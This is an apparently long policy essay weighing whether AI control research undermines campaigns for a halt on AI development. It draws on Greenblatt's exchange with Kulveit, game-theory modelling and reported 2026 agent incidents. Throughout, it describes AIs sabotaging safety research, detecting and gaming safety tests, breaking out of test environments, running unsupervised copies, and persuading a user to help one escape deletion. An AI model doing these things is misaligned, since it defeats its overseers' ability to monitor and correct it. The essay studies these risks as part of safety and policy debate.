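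It isn't clear that early AIs would sabotage safety research more than capabilities research. An early AI that wanted power might hold back capabilities research for fear of being wiped out by a later AI that didn't share its aims. One commenter could imagine cases of both kinds and saw no evidence that sabotage of safety was more common. But the commenter also noted that capabilities research has clearer measures of success, which makes sabotage harder to hide. Undetected sabotage would therefore affect safety research more, whatever the AI preferred, and control would do more to help safety. This argument is plausible, but it depends on control being able to catch sabotage in work that people find hard to check.

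In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen extends the objection to alignment work. He argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would give to anyone who had it, and that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. On this view, even a perfectly honest AI researcher adds to the risk.

Accelerating alignment and capabilities research equally could still change how long a halt would need to last. Suppose that at the present pace alignment would take 30 years and superintelligence 5, so that superintelligence would arrive 25 years too soon. If AI made both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment would take three years and superintelligence six months. A late halt that stopped capabilities research but let AI-assisted safety research continue would then have to last about two and a half years instead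 of 25. Governments might find that much easier to sustain, but they would have only six months to agree on it.

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* described a similar choice, in which people who want a pause can either start working for it now or wait until controlled AIs can help them, which leaves less time. Some people can do the first while others prepare for the second, so the two conflict only if they need the same people.

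### Whether control researchers would otherwise campaign for a halt

There are no reliable figures on how many control researchers would campaign for a halt if they stopped working on control, though the known staff totals put an upper limit on the number. If all 11 people at the two control organisations had joined PauseAI, ControlAI or MIRI in 2025, those groups would have grown from 35 staff to 46, which would matter to groups so small. But more than 1,000 other people were working in AI safety, so a campaign that needed staff would have had far more to gain by recruiting from them. Control researchers would probably find it easier to move to the neighbouring alignment work that Xu describes than to politics.

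Money is harder to trace, because no published figures separate what donors give to control from what they give to technical safety in general. Showing that control had taken money from the halt campaigns would require examples of donors who chose between the two.

Campaigners complain more about the status of technical safety work in general than about control in particular. In an online argument, a PauseAI leader said that many people in effective altruism, a movement that includes many AI safety researchers and donors, would not consider opposing the AI companies. She said this was because they had trained for technical safety work and it had the highest status. She also thought they feared losing their access to the industry and their reputation within it. She accused them of a double standard for welcoming small improvements in technical safety but counting a pause campaign as a failure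 unless it won a full international pause.

Her opponent agreed that building a large movement would be a success even without a full pause. But he asked what PauseAI had achieved so far and at what cost, and why she was so confident in the approach if there were no numbers. His question also applies to control research, because nobody has measured how much an extra control researcher reduces the risk. Comparing advocacy with control research therefore relies on judgement about both.

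Many researchers say they would support governments in slowing AI down but don't see what they personally could do to bring it about. One of them argued that plenty of technical work reduces the risk whether or not a slowdown happens, and that most of the people doing it should not switch to advocacy. Some of the PauseAI leader's own complaints support this. She said effective altruists knew very little about social movements and disliked the simple statements that campaigns need. People like that might make poor campaigners, and a bad spokesman could hurt a campaign more than his work helped it.

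How much someone gives up by staying in research depends on how dangerous they think AI development is without a slowdown. Another participant in that discussion put the chance of catastrophe without one at 95% to 97%. If that is right, technical work can do little to help unless it also makes a slowdown more likely or safer. Others, reportedly including Yudkowsky, think technical work speeds up AI more than it reduces the risk. On that view, an extra control researcher does harm even if that person would never have joined a campaign.

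Supporting a campaign takes much less time than joining one. One commenter remarked that it doesn't take an AI safety researcher long to say that PauseAI is good. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who worked on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, has gone further while continuing to work on aligning superintelligence. According to Tom Reed's write-up of an interview with him, Irving expects superintelligence in two to three years and thinks governments should slow the race now. He believes the companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will. He wants a slowdown, not a halt, but his example shows that someone can do technical research and still take part in the political argument. Researchers at AI companies may find it harder to speak as freely.

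Control researchers have themselves given a better reason for moving some effort into politics. The opening talk at the 2026 control conference suggested that the field may already have enough safety techniques, and that companies' unwillingness to give up capability for safety is holding it back. Shlegeris has made a similar complaint. If this is true, companies would often leave a new technique unused, and someone who could make them use the existing ones would do more good than another researcher. But that person could press for laws requiring control measures rather than for a halt, and some campaigners think such laws would make a halt harder to win.

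## Whether control research makes continued development look acceptable

Campaigners who distrust laws requiring control measures worry that safety work legitimizes continued frontier development by making it look acceptable to those who could stop it. The argument against control research is that companies can cite control as a reason to proceed, policymakers believe them, and support for a halt then falls. According to this argument, losing that support does more harm than the control measures do good, because the measures work only on early transformative AI and leave people exposed to superintelligence.

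The argument also assumes that companies would find it harder to defend continued development without control research. If they would have found another excuse that worked just as well, control research has not hurt the campaigns for a halt.

### What companies cite

Halt campaigners have complained for years that safety work gives companies an excuse to continue development. In 2023, Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and Gabe made this complaint about responsible scaling policies, in which a company states what safeguards it must have before it builds or releases more capable models. They reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that had proposed such policies, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground"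 between a moratorium and doing nothing. When the two campaigners asked for a halt, people told them there was an acceptable way to continue.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that companies use alignment work to seem safety-conscious and so avoid stricter rules, which it calls "align-washing". Another critic thought evaluations and scaling policies had become popular because companies found them palatable. A company that adopts them promises to stop development once stopping is justified, and can keep arguing that it isn't justified yet. Neither complaint singles out control research, but a company can adopt control measures with the same promise to stop later.

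Some company statements from 2026 come closer to supporting the charge that control research makes continued development look acceptable. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had paused its testing while it improved the isolation of its models, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Isolation is a control measure, so OpenAI was treating better control as what it needed to continue.

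Anthropic's models also hacked outsiders during tests. The company told Congress in a letter that the cause was best understood as misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the letter in a list of complaints that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The distinction matters politically because a developer can fix a misconfiguration with better safeguards, whereas misaligned goals would be a reason to stop development.

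Amodei went further in an essay of 30 November 2026. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage and disputes it. Amodei thus cites confidence in safety as a reason not to halt, although he does not say in the passage how much of that confidence comes from control.

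So companies do cite safety work in general, and OpenAI at least has made better isolation its condition for continuing, but they may not need safety work to continue. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes the safety tests of Astra, an OpenAI model that is very good at hacking. In around half of the tests, the model detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez also notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

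Greenblatt expected something like this in his exchange with Wei Dai. He agreed that control might become an excuse for building more powerful AI, but thought that companies would otherwise have found a different excuse, and that safety researchers should argue against this one when it came. He also favored working more on evaluation methods than on control techniques, because good evaluations would make it fairly clear when safeguards had failed, and critics could more easily call out a company that ignored the failure. Astra is a discouraging example, since the tests were inconclusive and the company went ahead.

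Control research could also make continued development look acceptable to a company's staff, investors and customers, some of whom might leave if they thought the company was being reckless. An engineer who worries about AI risk, for example, might stay because the company has a control team. If enough engineers did so, control research would help the company continue development even if politicians didn't know about it. Nobody has measured this effect, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of pay.

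### Whether policymakers and the public are persuaded

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist and Khan advise American policymakers that, with the right preparation, the United States might be able to manage the risks of automated AI research while AI's capabilities progress faster than they do today. A legislator could take this to mean that good safeguards make slowing down unnecessary, which is what campaigners fear. But Fist and Khan also want the government to prepare now in case it has to slow AI down later, so their advice helps the case for a late halt even if it weakens the case for an early one.

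President Trump gave a different reason for rejecting a slowdown, the fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, made a similar point in September: "You can't do safety from second place", a remark listed in Shapira (2026), *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*. If competition decides the matter, governments would probably have refused to halt even without control research. But stated reasons aren't always the real ones, and a president who is confident that companies can manage the danger may find it easier to prioritize competition with China.

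Public opinion looks more susceptible to this effect. Hardin reported an American poll, commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, in which only 5% supported the current lack of regulation and 64% said that no one should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Because that opposition depends on safety, a convincing claim of safety could reduce it. An accurate account of control research would not reduce it, since Redwood Research says that control won't work for arbitrarily powerful AI. But a company might reduce opposition by calling its systems "controlled" and leaving out this limit. A survey could test the effect by telling half its respondents about companies' control measures and comparing the two groups' support for a halt.

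Confidence in safeguards would reduce support for an early halt more than for a late one. A commenter on *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* wrote that someone who expects AI to turn out well if developers take feasible precautions would want the option of a future pause, as one more precaution, but would see a pause now as a catastrophic waste. If control research spreads this confidence, it hurts campaigns for an early halt and might even help people preparing for a late one.

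### Whether the lost support outweighs the safety gained

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a reason to think the lost support could matter a great deal. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If control research helps convince governments that they don't need such a deal, then in Lifland's view they lose the main thing that could keep people safe.

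Someone who agreed with Amodei would see much less harm. In the toy model, if the risk from superintelligence is lower, control research could reduce the chance of a halt by more before doing net harm. There is no evidence that control research has reduced that chance by even one percentage point, but none rules it out either.

The charge is also weaker against an individual researcher than against the whole field. Companies can already cite control research to justify continued development, so one more paper adds little to their case, though it might still reduce the risk if a company used it. Most control researchers would have to stop before companies lost this justification, and even then companies could cite alignment research, scaling policies and their own security teams.

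### Whether control makes dangerous AI profitable

Control could also make a halt harder to achieve even if it reassures no one, if Wei Dai is right that its commercial value speeds up the race. Control might make an AI that schemes against its owner useful enough to be a good product.

Greenblatt expected additional control research to have little commercial value. He considered an example in which control made powerful AI arrive six months sooner, when it would otherwise have been five years away. For that to happen, companies would have to be neglecting research that was worth a great deal to them. He guessed that AI progress might speed up by 5% if everyone who might do control research worked on capabilities instead, and that control research would have a far smaller effect. A 5% speed-up over five years saves about three months, so on his figures even moving the whole field to capabilities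 would produce only half of the six-month acceleration in his example.

He conceded that the objection would have more force if AIs were obviously scheming and did no useful work without control. Control would then lead companies to deploy more of them, partly because the AIs would be productive and partly because the companies would feel safer. He thought this situation would probably require a mistake by the AI, because a competent schemer would prefer to pass its tests and seem useful.

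The agent incidents of 2026 make part of this case less hypothetical. Agents misbehaved openly, and OpenAI held back some of its work until it could contain them better. The agents did not need to be schemers to cause this delay. However, a company that can't safely run an expensive model already has a strong reason to isolate it better, and would probably do so without help from outside researchers. The commercial argument is therefore more convincing about companies' own security work than about research on monitoring schemers, which a company could postpone without losing much business.

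### The moratorium game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest. Its model doesn't include control research, but it can help work out which way control might push governments. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Aguirre, work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

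In the model, two rival states each choose either to race or to pause. The state that wins safely receives a payoff of 1, and the other receives 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states suffer a loss of C. Winning after a pause is safe, while a state that wins by racing avoids catastrophe with probability s. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers.

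Racing also makes a state more likely to win. This boost is B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82% of the time instead of 50%.

Let P be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival is pausing, the state does best to pause too when

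C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

If its rival is racing, it does best to pause when

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

For equal states in a winner-take-all contest, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, so the outcome depends on diplomacy. Above 8.9, both pause whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range in which the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

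Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C have been rising since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls, summits and new safety institutes. Trump's objection concerns W, since he fears what China would gain by winning, and control research would not address that.

The following claims about control are inferences from the model, not findings of the paper. Control would mainly raise s, making a race less dangerous. In the model, B falls as s rises, so a safer race is also slower. Control research tries to make AI safer without slowing development much, so the table shows the result with and without that slowdown. The table assumes equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

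| Racing | Cost needed for a mutual pause to hold | Cost needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 15% risk, as in the paper | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Control halves the risk, with no loss of speed | 4.2 | 20.5 |
| Control halves the risk, and racing is slower | 2.5 | 5.9 |

In both cases, control makes a mutual pause harder to sustain, because a government must consider losing control of AI even more harmful before it will keep to the pause. If control makes the race slower as well as safer, a government becomes more willing to pause alone, because a rival that keeps racing gains less of an advantage.

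The inference best supports the legitimation charge when governments overestimate what control can do. Suppose two governments consider losing control three times as bad as a safe win is good. At a 15% risk, they could keep a mutual pause. If they believed control had halved the risk without slowing development, they would race. But the game is about superintelligence, for which Redwood doesn't expect control to work, so the true risk might still be 15%.

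Control research could also make a mutual pause more likely. Alarming results from control evaluations might convince governments that racing is more dangerous than they had thought, which would lower the cost needed for a mutual pause. A late halt would also carry some risk. If winning after a pause carried a 5% risk, and racing still carried 15%, the cost needed for a mutual pause would be 2.7 instead of 1.6. Control measures that halved the risk of the pause would lower that cost to 2.0. In the model, control discourages a pause if it makes racing safer and encourages one if it makes pausing safer, and the same techniques would probably do both.

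These numbers come from a simplified model. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as a single rational player that chooses once, between racing and pausing completely. They suggest adding a third choice, in which a state keeps developing superintelligence but concentrates more on safety, and expect that it would be rational only in very specific circumstances. This third choice is the closest to what companies propose when they cite safety work, so a model that included it would more directly test the charge that control research makes continued development look acceptable.

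### Whether control researchers should call for a halt

If the harm comes from companies presenting control as sufficient, control researchers could contradict them. The commenter on Wentworth's post who wanted these researchers to seek a pause openly was asking for much the same thing. The defender who replied that control was never the only plan could cite what Redwood Research wrote when it set out the strategy. Redwood suggested that the public consider asking companies both to ensure control and to avoid building wildly superhuman AI, which contradicts any company that claims control is enough. Redwood also thought that control requirements might become a target for regulation or an international agreement, but an agreement to require control would not stop development.

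Leahy and Gabe would not have accepted such a careful position from someone who privately wanted a halt. They had met many people in AI safety, business and politics who would have liked progress towards human-level AI to stop but considered that infeasible. These people therefore argued for milder policies and kept quiet about a halt, for fear that nobody would take them seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, since it predictably gives others a false idea of what AI safety researchers believe. They also thought it was self-defeating, since the demand for a halt seems extreme largely because people who agree with it won't say so, which makes those who do speak look like a fringe.

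As a remedy, they proposed that leading safety organisations announce that a sane world would stop AI development, and that otherwise there is more than a 10% chance that everyone will die. Safety staff at the companies would then repeat the statement. One commenter objected that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest, just as someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 if they don't hide their preference. Another asked whether most people at these organisations believed the proposed statement, and feared that the authors would treat honest disagreement as dishonesty.

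That last objection applies to many control researchers. Redwood wants superintelligence eventually, and Greenblatt thought a pause at the brink would be more useful than one today. If they demanded an immediate halt, they would be saying something they don't believe. Leahy and Gabe's own principle would instead require these researchers to say publicly up to what point they think control will work and what they want companies to do after that. Redwood has explained the first fairly plainly, though mostly to readers who already follow AI safety.

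In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, Ishual and co-authors describe circulating a short statement in support of a ban to people who had done technical safety research, mostly outside the leading companies. Some who agreed with the statement still declined to sign it because they disliked an ambiguous word, did not want a permanent ban, did not consider themselves experts, or thought the safety community should save its limited political influence for after a catastrophe.

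Ishual and co-authors reply that no law is permanent, and that the statement calls for something about as hard to reverse as the bans on human cloning or ozone-damaging chemicals. Signatories can also publish their reservations separately. They think waiting is harmful because well-funded opponents will go on confusing the public, and society will understand a catastrophe less well when it comes. They suggest that people who don't want to sign alone promise to sign once a certain number of colleagues have. This seems their most useful idea, since many of the objections are really about standing out.

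One commenter thought the organisers had caused the problem themselves and should have asked the main researchers what they would be willing to sign before drafting the statement. Either way, the episode suggests that more technical researchers support a ban than say so publicly, though it does not show how many of them work on control.

Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts, disagrees with people around her who worry about stopping AI too much. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she argues that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding an excessive halt, and that there is little risk of development never restarting. She also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous. If she is right, a control researcher who wants a halt has little reason to hold back from advocating one for fear that the resulting law would be too strict.

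### Why researchers don't endorse PauseAI

Someone can want a pause without endorsing PauseAI. On an online forum, a student asked why people in AI safety who want to slow AI down don't publicly support the organisation. Several answers concerned its policies. One person thought its proposed limits would cover systems that even many pessimists consider almost free of risk, and that more lenient limits would be more likely to become law. Another noted that PauseAI wants relatively responsible companies to pause even if their rivals don't, which many safety researchers oppose.

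Others doubted that a pause was possible or wise. One feared that a pause would only move AI development into secret military programmes, where safety research would be much harder. This is a serious objection to a badly enforced pause, but a weaker one to MIRI's draft agreement, which relies on tracking chips and inspecting facilities. One researcher admitted to feeling silly about supporting PauseAI, because protests lack the status of research and long policy reports.

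The answer most relevant to control came from someone who thought a pause wasn't going to happen. This person said that advocating one makes a researcher sound unreasonable and lets people ignore everything else the researcher says. They thought it was better to push for measures that need much less political support, "like convincing frontier labs to work on and implement control measures". Control competes with a halt here in the sense that this person chose to ask for one instead of the other. But they had already given up on a pause, and might have asked for some other modest measure if control research had not existed.

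The argument that outside researchers sound unreasonable when they discuss slowing AI down has weakened, because by the summer of 2026 senior staff at the leading companies were publicly discussing it too. A demand for an immediate, enforced halt still went well beyond what those companies wanted.

### What researchers had said by late 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter signed in July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei; Jan Leike of Anthropic; Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google; and Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment and risk. Redwood's staff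 don't work at a frontier company, so the letter was not meant for them.

The letter does not call for a halt. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Fortune (2026) that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought it had won such wide support partly because it asks for preparation rather than an immediate change of speed. It also avoids the words "pause" and "shutdown" and does not spell out the worst dangers, which he considered a strength. In June, ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* had criticised similar wording from Anthropic as deliberately vague and concluded that companies would not lead a slowdown.

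Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." His comment is hard to reconcile with the idea that working on AI inside a company always makes people defend continued development. However, his employer had endorsed the letter, and he took less risk than he would have by signing a call for a ban.

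Individual safety researchers had also become more outspoken since Leahy and Gabe wrote. Leahy and Gabe had described Christiano's silence as the loudest of all, but he called for a slowdown in November 2026. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), an Anthropic employee speaking only for himself, writes that safety depends on progress in safety research, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain AI development. On his account, control research belongs alongside restraint and does not replace it.

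Geoffrey Irving defended a more specific proposal in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). One leading company would stop its capabilities research and move the staff to alignment and products. If this did not lead others to pause, the company would resume training. Safety researchers could ask their own company to do this without waiting for a treaty, but the plan commits only one company to pausing and could end with nothing changed.

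Among defenders of control, the clearest support for a halt came in the discussion of Wentworth's post, where one said they would support a pause on superintelligence and would probably still want controlled AIs to help with research during it. Greenblatt favoured a pause only as part of a careful and very ambitious effort that restricted hardware and pressed hard for international agreement, and was not keen on pausing "for the wrong reasons". These statements would be much more useful to campaigners for a late halt than to those who want governments to stop AI development now.

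## Whether control prevents the incidents that would prompt a halt

Even if every control researcher called for a halt, their work might prevent the incidents that would persuade governments to impose one. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, made this objection in March 2025 in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk*. He offered it as a guess about how events would go, not a conclusive argument. Greenblatt answered him at length in the comments.

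### Kulveit's argument

Kulveit argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going reasonably well, but that if alignment is failing, some AIs will try to escape or gain power, and control affects what happens next.

Kulveit argues that a single agent would find it very hard to take over the world because many institutions would resist it. Nobody can easily overthrow the Chinese government, for example. He therefore thinks that in most cases where control would stop a misaligned AI, the rest of society would have stopped it anyway, after it had done some visible damage. He expects moderate damage to make people take serious action, including bringing the AI companies into line.

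When control works, the company stops the AI on its own premises, and only its staff know what happened. A frank account could threaten the company's survival, so Kulveit expects a vague statement that its safety systems "performed as designed". He doubts such a statement would change anything. But AIs capable enough to defeat the control measures would still escape. Control would thus replace some moderately large warning shots with ineffective ones and others with full takeovers.

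Kulveit gives the example of Sydney, a chatbot persona that Microsoft released in its Bing search engine in 2023 and that threatened some of its users. Sydney frightened people outside the AI companies, and others took up the slogan "free Sydney", an early demonstration of how humans might help an AI to escape. Kulveit guesses that proper control measures would have prevented all of this. He also points to aviation, where people in the industry knew about many dangers, but governments made safety a matter of public regulation only after people had died in accidents. Before that, some companies had fixed the problems and others had not.

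### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt took the concern seriously but doubted that it made control harmful on balance. Developers who look for misbehaviour are more likely to find evidence of misalignment, and he thought it would be surprising if the best way to get such evidence were to stop looking and wait for AIs to succeed. He asked Kulveit to name incidents that control would prevent, that would provoke a strong response from society, and that carried so little risk of permanent catastrophe that the warning was worth having.

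The clearest case Greenblatt could think of was a weak AI that escapes and tries to gain power despite having less than a 1% chance of success. It would have to be capable enough to escape, and its best plan would have to involve obvious damage. He thought this combination was unlikely. An AI might also cause havoc without any long-term plan, as Sydney did on a small scale, but he did not expect more incidents like Sydney and did not think the Sydney incident had influenced society much.

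Greenblatt worries most about quieter plans, in which an AI runs copies of itself inside the company without supervision, sabotages the company's research, or manipulates its staff. The public would see none of this, so only the company could catch it. Learning that an AI had run unsupervised copies also wouldn't be much more alarming than learning that it had tried to. Escape is the only case where a late discovery might provoke a much stronger reaction than an early one, but Greenblatt thinks an escape could also go unnoticed. He expects AIs to avoid killing people until they have a plausible chance of winning, and by then a warning would come too late.

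He also values control for reasons unrelated to warnings. If a scheming AI could use much of a company's computing power, the company's alignment research probably couldn't rescue it. Controlled schemers might do useful alignment work, and catching them repeatedly might show researchers how to correct them. Greenblatt said he would be much less enthusiastic about control if evidence were its only benefit. To show that control does net harm, Kulveit would have to show that the lost warnings outweigh these benefits too. He rejects at least one of them, since he doubts that schemers would do useful alignment work.

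### Who sees the evidence, and how stealthy a rogue AI would be

When Greenblatt wrote that "we" would catch an AI, he meant the company. Kulveit thought this wording hid the main problem, because a safety team can learn something alarming without the public or the government finding out. He asked whether Greenblatt expected any company to shut down after catching its new model sabotaging its work. Redwood's strategy depends on such a catch making a shutdown much more likely. But another commenter on *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* thought that OpenAI's published safety principles allowed it to keep using models it knew were misaligned, as long as it restricted what they could do.

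Kulveit's complaint here is about secrecy, and a law requiring companies to report what their control measures catch could address much of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) presents a framework for tracking signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. With such a system, governments would depend less on companies to volunteer embarrassing information.

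Disclosure would still leave open how stealthy a rogue AI would be. Kulveit thinks that seeking power invisibly is much harder than seeking it visibly, and that even quite clever AIs would make mistakes. An AI might, for example, convince an influential user that it was extremely useful to him and that its developer was about to delete it, and then get his help to escape. Without control, people could work out afterwards what had happened, but he expects the AIs that get past control measures to be smarter and sneakier.

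Greenblatt replied that this kind of escape would probably attract little attention. He assumed that the user would end up with a variant of a model that anyone could already download, so the public would already have had any warning it could get from that model. He also suggested that he might be imagining faster AI progress than Kulveit was. Slower progress would mean a longer period in which AIs could cause trouble but not hide it.

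Kulveit expects incidents of every size, from trivial to fatal, and thinks control would mainly prevent the small and moderate ones. Greenblatt expects few in the middle, because an AI able to kill many people would wait until it could win. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives some reasons to expect incidents in the middle. Companies replace their models often, so a model that expects replacement might act before it is ready. Models are also very good at some things and poor at others, and one might overestimate its chances. The essay claims only that warning shots are more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, not that they are likely. The agent incidents of 2026 support this claim to the extent that they were public and far from catastrophic.

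Kulveit was more optimistic about control measures that detect misbehaviour after the fact, which Greenblatt also favours. These make it easier to find out that an AI caused an incident, though they may not prevent it. Kulveit's objection therefore applies mainly to measures that block an AI's actions.

### How persuasive an incident would have to be

The late-halt formula from the toy model can show what must be true for Kulveit's argument to hold. Suppose a misaligned AI makes one early attempt to gain power. With control, the company stops it safely, and news of the attempt has a 5% chance of leading to a halt. Without control, the attempt becomes a public incident and might itself end in catastrophe. The table, which uses invented inputs, gives the chance of a halt that the public incident would have to produce for people to be equally safe with or without control.

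| Risk from superintelligence without a halt | Halt chance needed if the incident has a 1% risk of catastrophe | Halt chance needed if it has a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 6.1% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 9.1% | 50% |

Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal can accept Kulveit's exchange even if a disaster is only slightly more likely than a company's report to prompt a halt. If the disaster carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, someone who puts the later risk at 20% could accept the exchange only if the disaster prompted a halt at least half the time.

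These figures favour Kulveit by assuming that the attempt always becomes public. If people noticed only one attempt in three, half of the noticed attempts would have to produce a halt to reach the 16.7% in the middle row. For sabotage that nobody outside the company would ever notice, using control is plainly better, because going without it adds risk and gives no warning. The calculation also leaves out the people the incident hurts or kills.

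### Whether people would understand a disaster

Some advocates of a halt doubt that disasters persuade people without preparation. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, makes this case in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. She imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive-care units and kills several thousand patients to reduce costs and suffering. Hospitals first blame a power cut or a faulty update. Relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest, and some people may argue that the patients should not have been on life support anyway.

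Elmore thinks a warning shot works on people who already know that such an event would confirm that AI is dangerous, recognise it quickly, and see what to do next. ChatGPT was a warning shot for her because she knew enough about linguistics to grasp what it meant, and it led her to leave her job and found PauseAI US. She concludes that campaigners must do the same persuading whether or not a disaster comes.

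If she is right, preventing an incident does little harm to a halt campaign while few people are ready to interpret the incident, and more harm as campaigners succeed in preparing them. But a public that understands the danger would also need to see less damage to be convinced, and might take an attempt that a company stopped as seriously as one it failed to stop.

A reader of Elmore's essay quoted the writer Gwern, whose lesson from Sydney is the opposite of Kulveit's. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happened with Sydney, so its developers could treat the threats as a bug to patch, and other people found them funny. Gwern argues that each harmless near miss then made the next seem less important, just as plant operators get used to small faults before a serious accident.

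People might also react strongly and badly. Rob Bensinger argues in *RobBensinger's Shortform* that a warning shot may at best make people more afraid, without giving them the understanding they need to choose good policies, and that their first reaction could leave bad rules in place for a long time. Kulveit accepts that the response might be blunt or misguided, but thinks a blunt one could be good. His view is more plausible for an emergency stop to large training runs than for a lasting, detailed agreement like MIRI's.

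This exchange matters less if moderate incidents would not produce a useful response anyway, because control would then have no such response to prevent. One commenter on Kulveit's post expects society to ignore strange AI behaviour and respond suddenly when many people lose their jobs. The commenter thinks that by then either AI will be aligned well enough or a takeover will already have happened.

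### The doomed climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) made a more general version of the argument in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* ten months before Kulveit. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Giving it to her would harm her, because a fall now would break a few bones, while a fall from higher up could kill her.

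Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure is certain to occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Only the first premise requires certainty. The second and third are about what we expect on average, so the argument allows for luck, as when the climber might land on either pillows or spikes. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion, and ask anyone who dislikes the conclusion to decide which premise to give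 up.

Optimists would reject the first, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. The authors answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, whereas an AI can do damage without being precise. Using AI to improve safety might keep pace with the danger on average, but a single lapse would be enough for disaster, and a later lapse would do more harm.

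Others would deny the second premise by limiting the damage when AI fails. Cappelen and colleagues think this faces the same obstacles and could also delay the first failure. They allow for measures that both prevent a fall and soften it, like handles fixed to the rock that the climber could grab on her way down. Some control measures are similar. Restricting what an AI can access makes an attack less likely to succeed and could also reduce the harm from one that does.

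The replies most relevant to a halt concern what happens after the first failure. In one of the authors' examples, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. The authors agree that saving it is obviously right, even though this makes the first successful attack far larger. But with AI, they say, nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless, and an early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one.

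That possibility is central to Kulveit's argument, but Cappelen and colleagues say little about it. They answer those who hope to learn from failure by saying that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. A climber who falls from four feet and immediately starts again has only gained an extra injury, but an early fall helps her if it makes her stop or at least climb more carefully. In a footnote, the authors consider the view that a fall from higher up would permanently end all climbing, while a low fall would be too mild to do so. They call this view somewhat naive but admit they have no decisive answer to it.

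For AI, the footnote raises the question of how bad an incident must be before governments stop development. If a moderate incident is enough, control could prevent the event that would have brought a halt. If only a huge disaster would be enough, preventing moderate incidents does the campaign little harm, and control gives people more time to persuade governments by other means.

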